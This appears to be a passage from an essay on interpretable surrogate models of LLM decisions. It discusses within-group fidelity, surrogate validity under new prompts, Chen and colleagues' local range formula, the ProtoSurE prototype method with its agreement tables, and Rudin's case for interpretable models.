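A surrogate can score well by distinguishing between groups while predicting little within any of them. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, the log-odds of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and GPT-4o had a squared correlation of 0.66 across all questions. It was 0.42 among questions whose correct answer was "true" and 0.35 among those whose correct answer was "false".

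Suppose half of the questions have the answer "yes", and two LLMs both give log-odds that average 2 on those and −2 on the rest. Within each half, each LLM's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent of the other's. The correlation over all questions is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Its square, 0.64, is nearly the value for Llama and GPT-4o, even though neither LLM's log-odds would help to predict the other's once the correct answer was known.

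A regression surrogate can also fit poorly within a group. Han and colleagues' formula for GPT-4's estimates of heart risk fails for healthy people, but a single $R^2$ for all patients doesn't show this. Reporting the average error separately for healthy and ill patients would reveal the failure.

### New kinds of prompt

Held-out cases from a log resemble the cases used for fitting, so good fidelity on them is weak evidence of fidelity on unusual prompts. The repeated-word texts in Leemann and colleagues' experiments are an extreme example of such prompts, and an additive surrogate can't describe how the model responds to them.

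A surrogate can remain faithful to the model on new data. In the stroke study, the surrogates that the human analyst fitted to one set of patients had an average $R^2$ of 0.959 on patients who joined the trial later. This was a mild test because both sets of patients came from the same trial and had the same 25 variables. A company may face a bigger change if its users start writing longer prompts or asking about new subjects. It can measure the effect by testing last month's surrogate on this month's log.

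For local surrogates, Chen and colleagues try to calculate how far from the original case a straight line remains adequate. They change each stated weight by a random proportion between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ and approximate the surrogate's mean squared error as

$$\mathrm{MSE}(\delta) = \frac{1}{36}\lVert H\rVert_F^2\,\delta^4 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\delta^d}.$$

Here $H$ measures the curvature of the LLM's response, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the residuals, $n$ is the number of queries and $d$ is the number of factors. Widening the range makes the curvature error worse but reduces the error from noise. The best compromise is

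$$\delta^* = \left(\frac{9d\,\sigma^2}{n\lVert H\rVert_F^2}\right)^{1/(4+d)},$$

and Chen and colleagues discard any queries outside it. With five factors the exponent is 1/9, so doubling the curvature shrinks the range by 14%, and using ten times as many queries shrinks it by 23%. The formula applies to changes in stated weights, so it doesn't tell an analyst how much of a prompt can be rewritten before the surrogate fails.

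### Prototypes instead of coefficients

One response to low fidelity is to use a richer surrogate that people can still read. ProtoSurE, the surrogate in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026), scores each sentence of a text on its similarity to each of a set of prototypes, which are typical sentences learned from examples. It then multiplies the scores by fitted weights and adds up the results.

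In their example, a hotel review contains three sentences. The one about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 for a positive verdict, so the sentence adds 0.92 × 0.95, or about 0.87, to the positive score. A sentence about helpful staff adds 0.70 and one about breakfast adds 0.45. The positive score is therefore 2.02 and the negative score is 0.45, so the surrogate predicts that the LLM will call the review positive.

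ProtoSurE agreed with the LLMs' classifications 89.6% of the time on average, over four small open LLMs and four datasets. The average covers a wide range, as the results for three of the LLMs show:

| LLM | Film reviews | Hotel reviews | Encyclopedia topics | Consumer complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5% | 98.4% | 91.0% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 90.7% | 70.2% | 80.1% |
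| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 98.6% | 94.7% | 87.0% |

The 70.2% is surprising because the task was only to say whether an article is about a person, an animal, a building or a natural place. The surrogates of the other two LLMs did well on this task, so the smallest Llama model may have answered erratically. Whatever the cause, the average is misleading for this LLM.

Wei and colleagues also deleted sentences and reran the LLMs. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025), reports that deleting the sentence ProtoSurE ranked highest changed the LLM's decision in about 19% of cases, slightly more than the 16% for integrated gradients, an older method that needs access to an LLM's internals. A low rate doesn't by itself show that the ranking is wrong, since a review with five favourable sentences stays favourable when it loses one.

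The evidence is much weaker for GPT-4o-mini, the only closed LLM that Wei and colleagues tested. They report no agreement rate for it. Deleting the sentences that ProtoSurE identified as important lowered the LLM's probability for its answer by only 0.005, compared with 0.004 for the LLM's own explanations. The correlation between the ranking of the sentences and the effects of deleting them was −0.239, the best of the four methods, but a useful ranking should have a positive correlation.

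The prototypes are easy to read only if there are few of them. In the earlier version, agreement with Llama-3.1-8B on hotel reviews was 96.7% with ten prototypes and 98.2% with 100, so a set small enough for a person to inspect gave most of the agreement. Tests of the later version used up to 4,000. Even with ten, the similarity scores come from another neural network, and a reader can't check why two sentences get a high score.

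ProtoSurE is also additive, with sentences in place of words. In a review that reads "The brochure promised a spotless room. We did not get one," the first sentence resembles praise for cleanliness, and the surrogate cannot represent how the second cancels it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores sentence order and may miss interactions between sentences. They also warn that its explanations can mislead where the surrogate doesn't match the LLM.

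### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that any explanation that isn't perfectly faithful to a model is wrong somewhere, and that a perfectly faithful one could replace the model. She recommends using interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high.

A surrogate that only approximates the LLM can still be useful if its error is known. A company that wants to know why its LLM's refusals doubled last month can learn a lot from a surrogate that agrees with the LLM 90% of the time, and can then test the suspected cause on edited prompts. The surrogate is less useful to one person asking why the LLM turned down their application, because they can't tell from the overall 90% figure whether theirs is one of the cases it gets wrong.

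The company can easily detect part of the error by comparing the surrogate's prediction with the LLM's actual decision in each case, and give no explanation from the surrogate when they differ. But a surrogate can also predict a decision correctly and attribute it to the wrong feature. In the invented log of 10,000 requests, when a Welsh request names a drug, the surrogate correctly predicts a refusal and attributes it to the drug name, but the LLM would still refuse if the drug name were removed.

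For many uses of LLMs, Rudin's recommendation isn't practical, because no interpretable model can write code or hold a conversation. It is much more practical when the LLM's only output is a score or a category. For example, Han and colleagues' results suggest that the heart risk surrogate ranks real patients at least as well as GPT-4 does. If a hospital found the same in its own patients, it could correct the surrogate's overestimate of risk and use the formula instead of GPT-4. The coefficients would then describe exactly how the hospital calculates the risk.
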